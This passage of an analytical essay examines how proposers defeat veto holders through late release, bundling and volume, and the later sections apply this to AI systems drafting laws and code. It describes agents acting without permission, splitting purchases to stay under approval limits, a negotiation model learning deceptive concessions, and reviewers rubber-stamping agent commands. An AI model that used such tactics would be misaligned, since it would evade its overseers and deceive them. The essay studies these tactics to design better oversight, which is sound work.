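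Prior approval can also help proposers. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, courts and regulators both make mistakes, and replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient when an activity is worth more to society than the harm it risks. A firm that can rely on a regulator's approval has less reason to abandon useful work for fear of a mistaken court judgment.

### Halfway forms

Under an automatic stay, an act can go ahead until someone objects, and the objection stops it immediately. If a company loses a bid for a federal contract and promptly protests to the Government Accountability Office, work on the contract generally stops until the office rules, which it must do within 100 days. The contracting agency can override the stay for urgent reasons. Without the time limit, a company could easily obstruct a rival with a weak protest.

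A judge decides whether to stop the act with an interim injunction, and the objector usually has to show that she is likely to win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm. The order can be narrow. Judge Cobb's order on housing money preserved the funds without deciding who was right, and the Commission's order to keep Grail separate made the merger easier to undo.

A bond helps when one side couldn't pay for a mistake. American judges can require someone seeking an injunction to put up money in case the order proves wrong, though a large bond shuts out poor objectors. Proposers can also have to post bonds. Since 1977, US coal companies have had to do so before surface mining, to cover the cost of restoring the land. Bonds address Shavell's concern about people who can't pay, but only where money can repair the damage.

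Deemed approval protects proposers from a reviewer who never answers. Under Section 5, a voting change could take effect if the attorney general didn't object within 60 days, and an EU merger counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. This shifts the risk of overload to the veto holder, who consents by default when she falls behind.

### Which defence fits

Suppose 100 proposals arrive in a year. Each proposer loses 1 unit by waiting for full approval, and each harmful proposal does 30 units of irreversible harm unless someone stops it beforehand. Requiring full approval for every proposal loses 100 units, so it is better than later challenge if at least four proposals are harmful. Now suppose that every proposer gives notice and waits briefly, losing 0.2 units, and only the ten proposals that look suspicious undergo full review, losing another 1 unit each. The total loss is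 30 units, so this is better than later challenge if at least two proposals are harmful and the first screening catches them.

Later challenge suits acts that are easy to reverse and seldom harmful, especially if the proposer must pay for any damage. Rules triggered only by harm also cost less to enforce, because nobody has to examine the cases where nothing goes wrong (Shavell 2012). Prior approval suits a small number of identifiable acts that can't be undone, such as demolishing a listed building, and proposers who would not have to pay for the harm they cause. Notice and a short wait suit situations with many proposals and only a few dangerous ones, if the reviewer can identify those few early and a court can act before the wait ends.

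None of these fits an act that is both urgent and hard to undo, such as sending troops into a conflict. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 lets the president act first but requires him to withdraw forces after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress authorises them to stay. In principle, Congress can therefore end a deployment by doing nothing. Presidents have disputed whether the limit binds them, and Congress has no easy way to enforce it once fighting has begun.

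## Defeating reviewers with length, complexity and volume

Prior approval protects a veto holder only if she can judge a proposal in the time she has. A proposal may be too long to read before the deadline or too hard to assess even once read, or there may be too many proposals to check. More time helps with a long proposal but does little for a hard one. A legislator with no training in tax could spend a month on a tax bill and still not know who would pay more.

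Much complexity is unavoidable, because a law on bank capital or drug approval covers a complicated subject. Complexity becomes a tactic when the proposer adds it, or leaves it in, so that the reviewer will miss something. One way to tell is to ask whether a plainer text would have the same effect and, if so, why the proposer won't use it. The reason may be innocent, since drafters like to reuse wording that courts have already interpreted.

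### Late release in the House of Representatives

Party leaders in the US House decide when a bill reaches the floor and often what it contains. No single member has a veto, but leaders need a majority, so they benefit if members don't find reasons to vote no. Late on 12 February 2009, negotiators filed the final text of an economic stimulus bill, about 175,000 words long. Debate began 13 hours later, and the House passed the bill by mid-afternoon with only seven Democrats opposed. Curry (2011), in *Information Control*, a dissertation on congressional leadership, calculates that reading the final text once at an ordinary pace would have taken about 14.5 hours. The text had grown by more than 60,000 words since the House passed its own version less than two weeks earlier.

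Curry developed the argument in the book *Legislating in the Dark*. Most members lack the time and staff to study bills, so they depend on their leaders for information, and leaders can emphasise some provisions and bury others.

For the dissertation he examined 275 important bills from 2001 to 2008, counting the hours between the last committee's report and the start of debate. Bills on the Speaker's priorities waited 127 hours on average, compared with 228 for the rest. They were also longer, averaging about 36,000 words compared with 23,000. But 36,000 words take only about three hours to read, so these averages don't show that members were overwhelmed. Some individual bills did leave members too little time. In 2008 the House began debating a dense 100-page energy tax bill after a wait of two minutes.

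The evidence for late release is stronger than the evidence for padding. After Curry controlled for how contested each bill was and several other factors, the Speaker's priority bills were still almost 70 per cent more likely to have their wait cut short. The difference in length was no longer distinguishable from chance, though the priority bills covered almost one more subject on average. A short wait doesn't prove concealment, since leaders may hurry the bills they care about most.

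Curry's result on lobbying seems to bear more directly on concealment. Waits were shorter for bills on subjects where interest groups spent more, and he infers that leaders wanted to deprive members of a rival source of information. However, he assigned each bill the total lobbying spending on all the subjects it covered, so a high total may partly reflect the bill's breadth. If his inference is right, a reading period is useful mainly because it gives lobbyists and other outsiders time to read the text and tell members what they find.

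Curry also interviewed 30 members and staff. A leadership aide told him that when a 1,500-page bill is moving quickly, "You can certainly cherry pick what you give to them." The aide also thought telling members to read the bill was almost disingenuous, because few would understand a clause that changes a few words of an existing law. Curry later similarly argued that members need expert staff of their own as well as time to read.

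Leaders do explain a bill when they need to keep their members' support. One aide recalled that during the health care debate of 2009 and 2010, Democratic leaders spent days taking members through the bill section by section. Some members, particularly moderates, distrusted their leaders' summaries, so leaders who withhold information risk losing their support.

### The record of the 72-hour rule

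In 1970 Congress introduced a three-day wait before the House could vote on conference reports, the final versions that negotiators from the two chambers agree on. The House often waived the rule, according to GPO's collection of House precedents. The wait could also be shorter than three full days, because a text released on Monday evening could come up on Wednesday morning.

In 2019 the House changed the three days to a full 72 hours. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2025), the wait covers committee reports, bills that no committee has reported, and conference reports. The House can avoid it in several ways:

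- Two-thirds of members voting can suspend the rules. In 2021 and 2022, 783 of the 1,106 measures that reached the floor went through this procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most were probably uncontroversial, since they needed support from both parties.
- A simple majority can adopt a special rule that waives the wait. A special rule normally has to wait one legislative day itself, but the majority can waive that too, with an earlier special rule.
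- The House can start a new legislative day by adjourning briefly. In June 2016 the Rules Committee presented a special rule at 1:23 a.m. The House adjourned at 1:34, met again at 2:30 and took up the rule three minutes later.
- A special rule can rewrite the bill, and changes made in this way after introduction don't restart the 72 hours. The current majority has promised to wait until the third calendar day after releasing a major amendment of this kind, but only in a party protocol.

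Within weeks of the change, the Rules Committee had written waivers into the terms of debate for six spending bills, according to The Washington Times (2019). Some appear to have been unnecessary precautions. In June 2026 the committee voted 6 to 3 to waive the one-day wait for certain special rules (House Rules Committee, *Waiving a Requirement of Clause 6(a) of Rule XIII*, 2026).

A majority determined to pass a bill quickly can do so, but leaders who want a waiver must win a separate vote on it, unless two-thirds of the House will suspend the rules. Members of the majority party who don't understand a bill could join the minority to defeat the waiver without taking a position on the bill. They seldom do, because defying their leaders on procedure can hurt them as much as opposing the bill.

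### The cherry-picking trap

A reviewer who suspects that a proposer is hiding something may also refuse good proposals. In 1919 the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles partly over Article X, which committed members of the League of Nations to come to one another's aid. President Wilson described the obligation as moral rather than legal but would not rewrite the article, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge took the vague wording as a sign of a hidden purpose. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model in which such distrust can be rational.

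In their example, each possible policy gives the proposer a gain of x and the reviewer a gain of 2 − x, while the existing policy gives both 0. Both therefore benefit when x is below 2, and only the proposer benefits when it is above 2. The values of x are random, with an average of 1 and a few large values, and about 86 per cent of policies benefit both.

The proposer sees eight such policies and puts one forward. The reviewer can evaluate it a quarter of the time. Otherwise she knows only that he chose it from eight options.

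If she could never evaluate a proposal, he would always choose the highest number. With eight options the highest averages 2.72, so she would lose 0.72 on average by approving, and she would refuse. With three options the highest averages 1.83 and she would approve, but with four it averages 2.08 and she would refuse.

Suppose a reviewer can evaluate a quarter of proposals and approves all the ones she can't evaluate. The proposer's favourite policy is worth 2.6 to him, but she would reject it if she could evaluate it. The best policy that also benefits her is worth 1.8 to him and is certain to pass. His favourite passes three-quarters of the time, so proposing it is worth 1.95 to him on average, and he chooses it over the safe policy. He would do the same whenever his favourite was worth over a third more to him than the safe policy. This happens so often that approving everything she can't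 evaluate would leave her worse off on average.

Always refusing proposals she can't evaluate is no better for her. A harmful policy would then never pass, so he would offer a beneficial one whenever he had one, and she would be wrong to refuse it. The only stable outcome is for her to approve such proposals some of the time, in this case about 17 per cent. The policy worth 1.8 to him then passes about 38 per cent of the time, for an expected value of 0.68, while the one worth 2.6 passes 13 per cent of the time, for an expected value of 0.33, so he proposes the first. He now cherry-picks only if his favourite is worth about three times as much to him as the safe choice.

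As a result, he offers a policy that benefits both sides about 84 per cent of the time, but only 34 per cent of proposals pass. She approves the beneficial proposals she can evaluate, which are 21 per cent of all proposals, and another 13 per cent that she cannot evaluate.

| How the proposal is chosen | Proposer's average gain | Reviewer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
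| Someone draws one of the eight at random | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| The proposer can bind himself to offer only policies that benefit both, when he has one | 1.47 | 0.53 |

Random selection is better for both the proposer and the reviewer because it removes her reason for suspicion. The average policy is worth 1 to each side, so she approves whatever she can't evaluate. The proposer gains about 55 per cent by giving up control. In practice he would probably write the list and could fill it with policies he likes, which the model rules out.

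As the number of options grows, almost every proposal would benefit both sides, but the share that passes falls towards a quarter. In another version, the proposer searches for policies over time. When he finds them twice as fast, his gain falls by 44 per cent and the reviewer's by 35 per cent, because she expects him to hold out for one that suits him. AI systems able to generate many drafts could make this problem worse.

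Explaining proposals to the reviewer helps both sides because more of them pass, even though the proposer behaves no better. With the example's figures, this continues until she can evaluate about two-thirds of the proposals, when she starts approving all those she can't. Beyond that point, further scrutiny benefits her but reduces his gain.

### When a choice of options helps

A rule could require the proposer to offer two policies instead of one. If the reviewer cannot evaluate them, she picks one at random, so her expected payoff is the average from his two favourites instead of the payoff from his top choice. She would then approve when he has up to six policies to choose from, instead of up to three.

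With eight options and a one-in-four chance that the reviewer can evaluate them, the same rule backfires, cutting the approval rate from about a third to about a quarter. When the proposer could offer only one policy, he had to choose between one that an informed reviewer would accept and one that exploited an uninformed reviewer, but with two he can offer both. An uninformed reviewer refuses both because she might pick the bad one. The proposer is worse off, but the reviewer is slightly better off because she takes the good one when she can evaluate the pair.

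The remedy is a broader menu. Ali and colleagues show that when this example has many options, the menu must contain at least 37 per cent of them to win an uninformed reviewer's approval. By the same arithmetic, three out of eight would be enough, since his three favourites average just under 2. This is a reason to doubt rules that ask for three candidates from hundreds of applicants.

### Rubber-stamping or too much refusal

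People usually worry that an overloaded reviewer will approve everything, as the House majority came close to doing in 2009. In the cherry-picking example, the reviewer instead refuses most of what she sees. Whether overload leads to approval or refusal depends largely on four things.

The most important factor is the fallback, which is what the reviewer gets if she refuses. In the example, it is 0. If it were −1, as it might be with a must-pass bill, she would approve every proposal she couldn't evaluate, because even the proposer's favourite of eight leaves her with −0.72 on average. So a proposer who wants approval for something obscure benefits from presenting it just before a deadline.

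It also matters whether the reviewer considers why the proposer chose this proposal. If she treated it as a typical policy, she would expect to gain 1 and approve it, but she would lose 0.72 if he had cherry-picked it. An official also has good reason to sign if others blame her for delay but not for the harm a bad decision causes.

Whether flooding a reviewer with proposals works also depends on what happens to the ones she never reaches. If silence counts as consent, as it did for voting changes under Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act, the proposer gains. If silence counts as refusal, unread proposals pile up, including the good ones, and flooding hurts the proposer unless the backlog becomes so embarrassing that the reviewer starts approving proposals without checking them.

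The cherry-picking model is theoretical, and its historical cases are only illustrations. Senators also objected that Wilson had negotiated the treaty without consulting them, and some disliked its substance. The model covers only a single proposal, whereas House leaders deal with the same members for years and can lose their trust.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

Volume can also come from outsiders. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million, and in 2021 the New York attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign for repeal that submitted about 8.5 million comments using real people's names without their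 consent, though investigators did not find that the companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old student used software to submit about 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

The commission voted for repeal that December. An agency has to consider the arguments in comments but needn't follow the majority, so the fake comments didn't compel the repeal, and the public had no veto to circumvent. The fake comments mainly made the total useless as a measure of opinion and buried the genuine comments. The Stanford researcher Ryan Singel later picked out about 800,000 comments that weren't copies of standard texts, and almost all opposed the repeal. People who write their own comments aren't a representative sample, but the commission could have learned much more from them than from the total.

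### Reading periods, page limits, summaries and samples

A reading period helps reviewers deal with long bills. Someone reading eight hours a day could read about 288,000 words in three days, so a real 72-hour wait would have been long enough for the stimulus bill. The wait would protect reviewers better if waiving it always took two-thirds of the House and every major change restarted it. But a large minority could then delay urgent bills. In January 2019 neither party raised major objections when the House moved quickly to end a shutdown, which suggests that a two-thirds requirement wouldn't block every emergency measure.

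Page limits can be evaded. In 2023 Congress limited most federal environmental impact statements to 150 pages but excluded appendices, so agencies can move material there. A legislative drafter could shorten a bill by referring to other laws instead of spelling out their effect, or by leaving the details to an agency. Either would make the bill quicker to read but harder to assess. Page limits seem to work better for court briefs, because lawyers trying to persuade a judge have a reason to be clear.

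A summary saves reading time but gives power to whoever writes it, as Curry's leadership aide described. California's voter guide deals with this problem by printing a neutral official's analysis of each ballot measure alongside arguments from both sides. A stricter rule would make any provision left out of the official summary ineffective. Proposers would then have a strong reason to disclose everything, but courts would have to decide how much detail is enough, and some summaries would grow almost as long as the bill.

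A reviewer who receives too many proposals to read can examine a random sample. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 proposals made each year are harmful, and she can examine 100. She has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful proposal, but on average she catches only two. Sampling can therefore show that a proposer is abusing the process, but it doesn't stop most of the harm. If the proposer gains 5 from each harmful proposal she misses, he must expect to lose more than 45 for each one she catches, or he'll keep trying.

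A reviewer who checks only a sample of proposals should choose it after they arrive, so that the proposer can't put the harmful ones where she won't look. She should also examine every proposal that would be hard to undo.

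## AI systems as proposers

An AI system acts as a proposer when it drafts a text or plans an action and people then approve or reject it. A minister might sign or reject a regulation that the system wrote, or an engineer might approve or block a change to a program. They can often edit the draft too, but someone without the time or knowledge to edit can only say yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal's model applies unchanged, since it assumes only a proposer that favours some outcomes and a veto holder with a fallback.

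### What becomes of human approval

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover by machines. People steer these systems partly by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments have also needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so could not neglect them for long. If AI removes that need, Kulveit and colleagues expect votes and purchases to have much less influence.

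Kulveit and colleagues think formal approval could continue after it has stopped meaning much. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Checking the answers might require more AI. The paper lists compulsory human oversight of critical decisions among the possible remedies, but expects limits on AI influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps". Each limit gives up some of the value AI could produce, so the stricter it is, the more a company gains by evading it. A country that keeps its limits may also fall behind one that doesn't.

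This argument is largely about the fallback. If refusing an AI system's plan means losing business to a rival that accepts such plans, the veto holder will accept worse plans. The fallback also worsens when organisations stop training people who could write an alternative. Because nobody has to intend any of this, it would be a failure of the veto rather than a circumvention, as with the six officials who moved a policy too far.

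The argument is speculative as a forecast for whole societies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. If people noticed the loss and slowed AI development, the process might stop well short of the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### What capability adds to each tactic

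Some claims about how AI could help a proposer have much better support than others. A claim is demonstrated if people have observed the effect in real use or in an experiment. It is plausible if it follows from what current systems can do, and speculative if it also depends on abilities or aims that remain hypothetical.

**Bundling.** A bill with 20 optional clauses has more than a million possible versions. If the proposer knew what the veto holder would accept, ordinary software could search for the version that suits him best and still passes. AI could help him predict what she would accept by studying her past votes, letters and speeches.

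The number line shows how this knowledge helps the proposer. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the proposer wants 5, as before, but he knows only that the veto holder's ideal lies between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely. His best offer is 1.5, which she accepts three-quarters of the time. On average she ends up about 0.56 better off than with the fallback. If he could predict her ideal exactly, he would offer twice her ideal, and she would always accept and gain nothing, so her gain in the first case came from his uncertainty. AI will plausibly reduce this uncertainty, though people with a veto can change their minds or keep their views to themselves.

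In an experiment published in 2017, researchers at Facebook trained simple language models to divide a set of objects by negotiating in English, and rewarded them for the value of what they obtained. Some models learned to feign interest in an object that was worth nothing to them so that they could concede it later. The experiment was only a small game, but a false concession of this kind could make a hostage-taking package look like a logroll.

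An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as writing about them, can finish a task before anyone objects. Suppose one makes 200 changes to a company's records overnight. If the manager needs ten minutes to check and reverse each change, undoing them all takes more than 33 hours, so she may keep some that she would have refused if asked first. The speed matters much less if a single command can restore the old records.

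AI agents sometimes act without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such incidents involving their own agents in 2026. It is still speculative that an agent would choose an action because people would find it hard to undo.

**Threshold splitting.** Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $1,000 without approval, and the agent needs equipment worth $5,000, which it can buy in one order or in six. If its developers rewarded it for finishing tasks quickly, it may tend to place six orders because none of them needs approval. It could plausibly do this without aiming to evade the manager. In that case, the company could detect the splitting by keeping a running total of the agent's spending, but not by looking for intent.

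**Volume.** It is demonstrated that AI can produce more than people can review. The best evidence comes from software development.

### When developers doubled their output

Software teams usually submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged. The reviewer can ask for corrections as well as refuse the change, so she has more than a simple veto.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Because the company's logs recorded when each developer began using AI tools, the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after, adjusting for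 the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

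Output per developer doubled and more people at the company submitted work, so total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without commenting. If the figures all start from the same months, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human reviewer.

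The study's main estimate is that AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase in a developer's output, though some of its other methods give smaller estimates. The true effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The company also had unusually good conditions for AI, including no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. But the effect on reviewers depends on how much work reached them, whatever caused the increase.

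Nobody at this company was trying to evade review. The study shows that a higher volume of changes reduces human review, but it doesn't show that harmful changes got through as a result. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the changes may have done damage that these measures miss, such as adding code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

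The target counted pull requests, so the company's developers could have met it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they apparently didn't. This is only weak evidence against threshold splitting, though, because the study describes no size below which a change escaped review.

Human review of open-source projects is also thin, but AI may not be the only reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for the rest. This gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the work, so it may reflect differences between developers. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of the pull requests from what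 the paper calls fleet operators, who presumably run many agents at once, down from about half in early 2024.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests combining human and AI work were closed without an explicit review. Developers who didn't own the code they were changing got this work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, though we would normally expect reviewers to be more careful with outsiders.

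### Small insertions in statutes

In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, published on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier worry about microlegislation, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests. Their example is a bill presented as protecting students, which Microsoft's lobbyists had wanted as a way to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. Lobbyists have long done this without AI, but Sanders and Schneier expect AI to make it more common and more effective. According to The Washington Times (2023), they think must-pass bills are especially vulnerable, because legislators would struggle to notice a small change that is worth a great deal to a lobbyist's client.

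A small change inserted into a larger bill combines bundling with volume, because the veto holder probably doesn't know it is there. An AI system could compare thousands of small changes to a statute and estimate who would gain from each, which few lobbying firms could afford to do by hand. The threat is plausible, but the essay argues for it by extrapolating from what human lobbyists do.

Legislators have passed a text without knowing that AI wrote it. Sanders and Schneier (2025) point out in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that AI drafting needs no change in procedure, only one legislator or assistant who uses the tool. In 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. After the council passed it unanimously, he revealed that ChatGPT had written it and said his colleagues would not even have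 voted on it if they had known. If he was right, withholding this information got a seemingly harmless ordinance past a council that would otherwise have refused it.

### Governments that draft rules with AI

In December 2025 officials at the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 staff how Google's Gemini model could draft regulations. ProPublica reported the following month that the presenter expected the model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days and thought Gemini could write a first version in 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." The department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

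The plan may have been partly for show. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim marketing. The draft Gemini produced at the demonstration also seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that can send rules back, is the first outside reviewer of such a draft. The agency must then usually publish its proposal, consider public comments and justify the final rule. Courts can then strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they often look closely for errors of fact and logic (Ascher, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, 2026). Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules linked to AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds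 New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

Issuing so many rules could therefore backfire on the department. But courts examine only the rules that somebody challenges, and opponents would have to find the errors and pay for each case. If the department issued ten times as many rules, its opponents would probably have to leave more of them unchallenged.

Staff cuts have also made it harder for the department to do without the drafts. It has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so an official who rejects a draft from Gemini has fewer colleagues who could write a better one. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar problem on a larger scale, in which the alternative to using AI gets worse, though the department's cuts happened for other reasons.

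In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved an AI system that would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the effects of laws and "regularly suggest updates", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The government expects it to make legislation up to 70 per cent faster. The system was still in development in November 2026, and the government hopes to open it to public bodies and legislators in 2027. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that it will identify gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. A government white paper makes human judgement the final authority, according to Nandkeolyar's *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*.

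Under this plan, the same system would measure how well a law works, decide that it has a gap and write the remedy. The specialists would then depend on the proposer to tell them how well the existing law works, which is what they would be left with if they rejected the change. If the system exaggerated that law's faults, they could approve changes they would otherwise have rejected, much as Oregon's voters did when they overlooked state aid. This could plausibly happen with any system of this design, but this one has no track record yet.

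### Motives, AI reviewers and rivals

A drafting tool may have no motive to use these tactics, but its user may. Zerzan wanted volume, and a lobbyist wants the clause that pays his client. The Facebook experiment also suggests that a system can learn a deceptive tactic just from being rewarded for getting a good deal. An office could produce a similar effect by accident if it kept adjusting its drafting tool to increase the share of drafts that managers sign. The tool would then favour drafts that are easy to approve, whether or not they are good. The idea that AI systems will want to weaken human vetoes for purposes of their own is much more speculative.

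Reviewers could also use AI to go through a 1,500-page bill overnight and flag clauses that benefit a single company, which would help against the insertions that Sanders and Schneier describe. Suppose the tool catches 95 per cent of them. If a proposer hides 20, and the tool's chance of missing one doesn't depend on the others, there is a 64 per cent chance that it misses at least one. But it would also catch 19 on average, which would make reviewers more suspicious of the proposer's next bill.

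This defence works best if the human reviewer uses what the tool finds. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI review partly replaced human review, and late in the study period the company began to approve some changes automatically. That may well be sensible for routine code, but people there no longer decide on each change.

Finally, rival systems could expose one another. In a legislature, the opposition has an incentive to run its own model over the majority's bill and publish what it finds, much as Senate Democrats publicised the parliamentarian's advice on the White House ballroom money. This works only if the opposition has access to the text and enough time before the vote. Rivals may also prefer to make a deal at a third party's expense. Inside a single government department there may be no rival, and one company's model might both write the draft and check it.

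## Designing human approval of policy drafted by AI

Suppose a mayor's office uses an AI system to draft next year's city budget. The draft has 40 items, and the council has ten hours to decide on it. The simplest procedure is a single vote at the end. That vote would bundle 40 decisions together, a refusal might leave the city without money, and 15 minutes per item isn't long enough to examine most of them. A better procedure needs a rule against each tactic, and the rules have to suit how people behave when checking a machine's work.

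### What people catch

Many governments treat human approval as the main safeguard when they use algorithms to make decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for such oversight and found that they assume, with little evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most research suggests they can't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be right three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more.

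Green also thinks an ineffective check does harm, because it makes a poor system look safe and shifts the blame to whoever checked it last. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigation, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Much of this evidence concerns predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A reviewer can't look up the answer, and agencies buy these tools because they are supposed to predict better than the reviewer. A budget item is easier to check, since a councillor can compare it with last year's and ask what the money buys. This could make a large difference to over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, cites research showing that explanations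 do reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out.

Recent experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They corrected its mistakes less often when correcting took more effort, or when they thought well of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants identified something themselves, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong AI recommendation was 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other.

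Reviewers can miss far more when the requests are routine. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default to approve its commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests, most of which were probably harmless. The company then hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

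Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. But the decline within a session is hard to explain that way.

Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its single requests. They may have wanted a different plan, but the gap suggests that people think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones. Asking people to decide before they see the system's answer also helps, according to both Green and *Trusting the Tool*. Participants in the West Point study answered first, which may partly explain their much lower error rates, though the tasks are too different for a proper comparison.

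### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control.

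In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that they now start in December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, and in August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

The mayor's drafting system would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives systems that draft court judgments as an example, but Annex III doesn't mention drafting budgets or laws. But if one of the 40 items in the draft paid for a system to decide who qualifies for public assistance, that system would be high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

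Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't limit how many decisions one person has to check or specify what happens when she refuses. A regulator could argue that an impossible workload makes oversight ineffective, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily measure effectiveness.

Anthropic's experiment suggests a way to measure how well the council reviews a draft. The city could plant a few known faults in a practice draft and count how many the council finds. Green wants evidence of this kind before an agency adopts an algorithm, along with a written justification that the public reviews and approves. For the budget, that would mean a vote on the drafting system months before it produced its first draft. The council would have to find time for the practice round, and someone would have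 to keep the planted faults out of the real budget.

### Separating the items

The council votes on each item separately to prevent bundling. The mayor's office may link items only if it declares the link in advance and gives a reason. Suppose the draft links a new tram stop to the parking charge that pays for it. Neither makes sense alone, so the council decides on them together.

An AI system might draft a city budget that ties road repairs, which everyone wants, to a new headquarters for the mayor's staff, which the council doesn't want. If a person had drafted the budget, outsiders could rarely tell whether he would have funded the repairs anyway. With an AI system, the council can have the budget drafted again with the headquarters ruled out. If the new draft still includes the repairs, the link was probably meant to pressure the council. The test isn't conclusive, because whoever writes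 the system's instructions can tell it to drop the repairs whenever the headquarters is ruled out.

Separate votes also break up fair trades, such as the council accepting the headquarters in return for a swimming pool that the mayor would rather not build. Fox and Polborn's alternating line-item veto would protect this trade, because the mayor could answer a strike against the headquarters by striking the pool. The mayor, not the AI system, should have the right to strike items, because voters can hold the mayor responsible for the trade. The main drawback is that the rule is untested.

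The mayor's office also has to file the whole draft before the first vote, so that it can't adapt each proposal to the result of the previous vote, as the agenda setter does in Ali and colleagues' model.

### Refusal and choice

If the council refuses an item, last year's amount continues, much as it would under an automatic continuing resolution. Suppose the city spent $10 million on road repairs last year, the council wants to spend $11 million and the draft proposes $14 million. By Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning, the council would accept up to $22 million if refusal meant no repairs, but no more than $12 million if last year's amount were the fallback. The city's finance officer should state the fallback for each item, so that councillors don't misjudge it as Oregon's voters did.

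Like an automatic resolution, this default favours the status quo, so flood defences that the city has never funded get no money until the council agrees on them.

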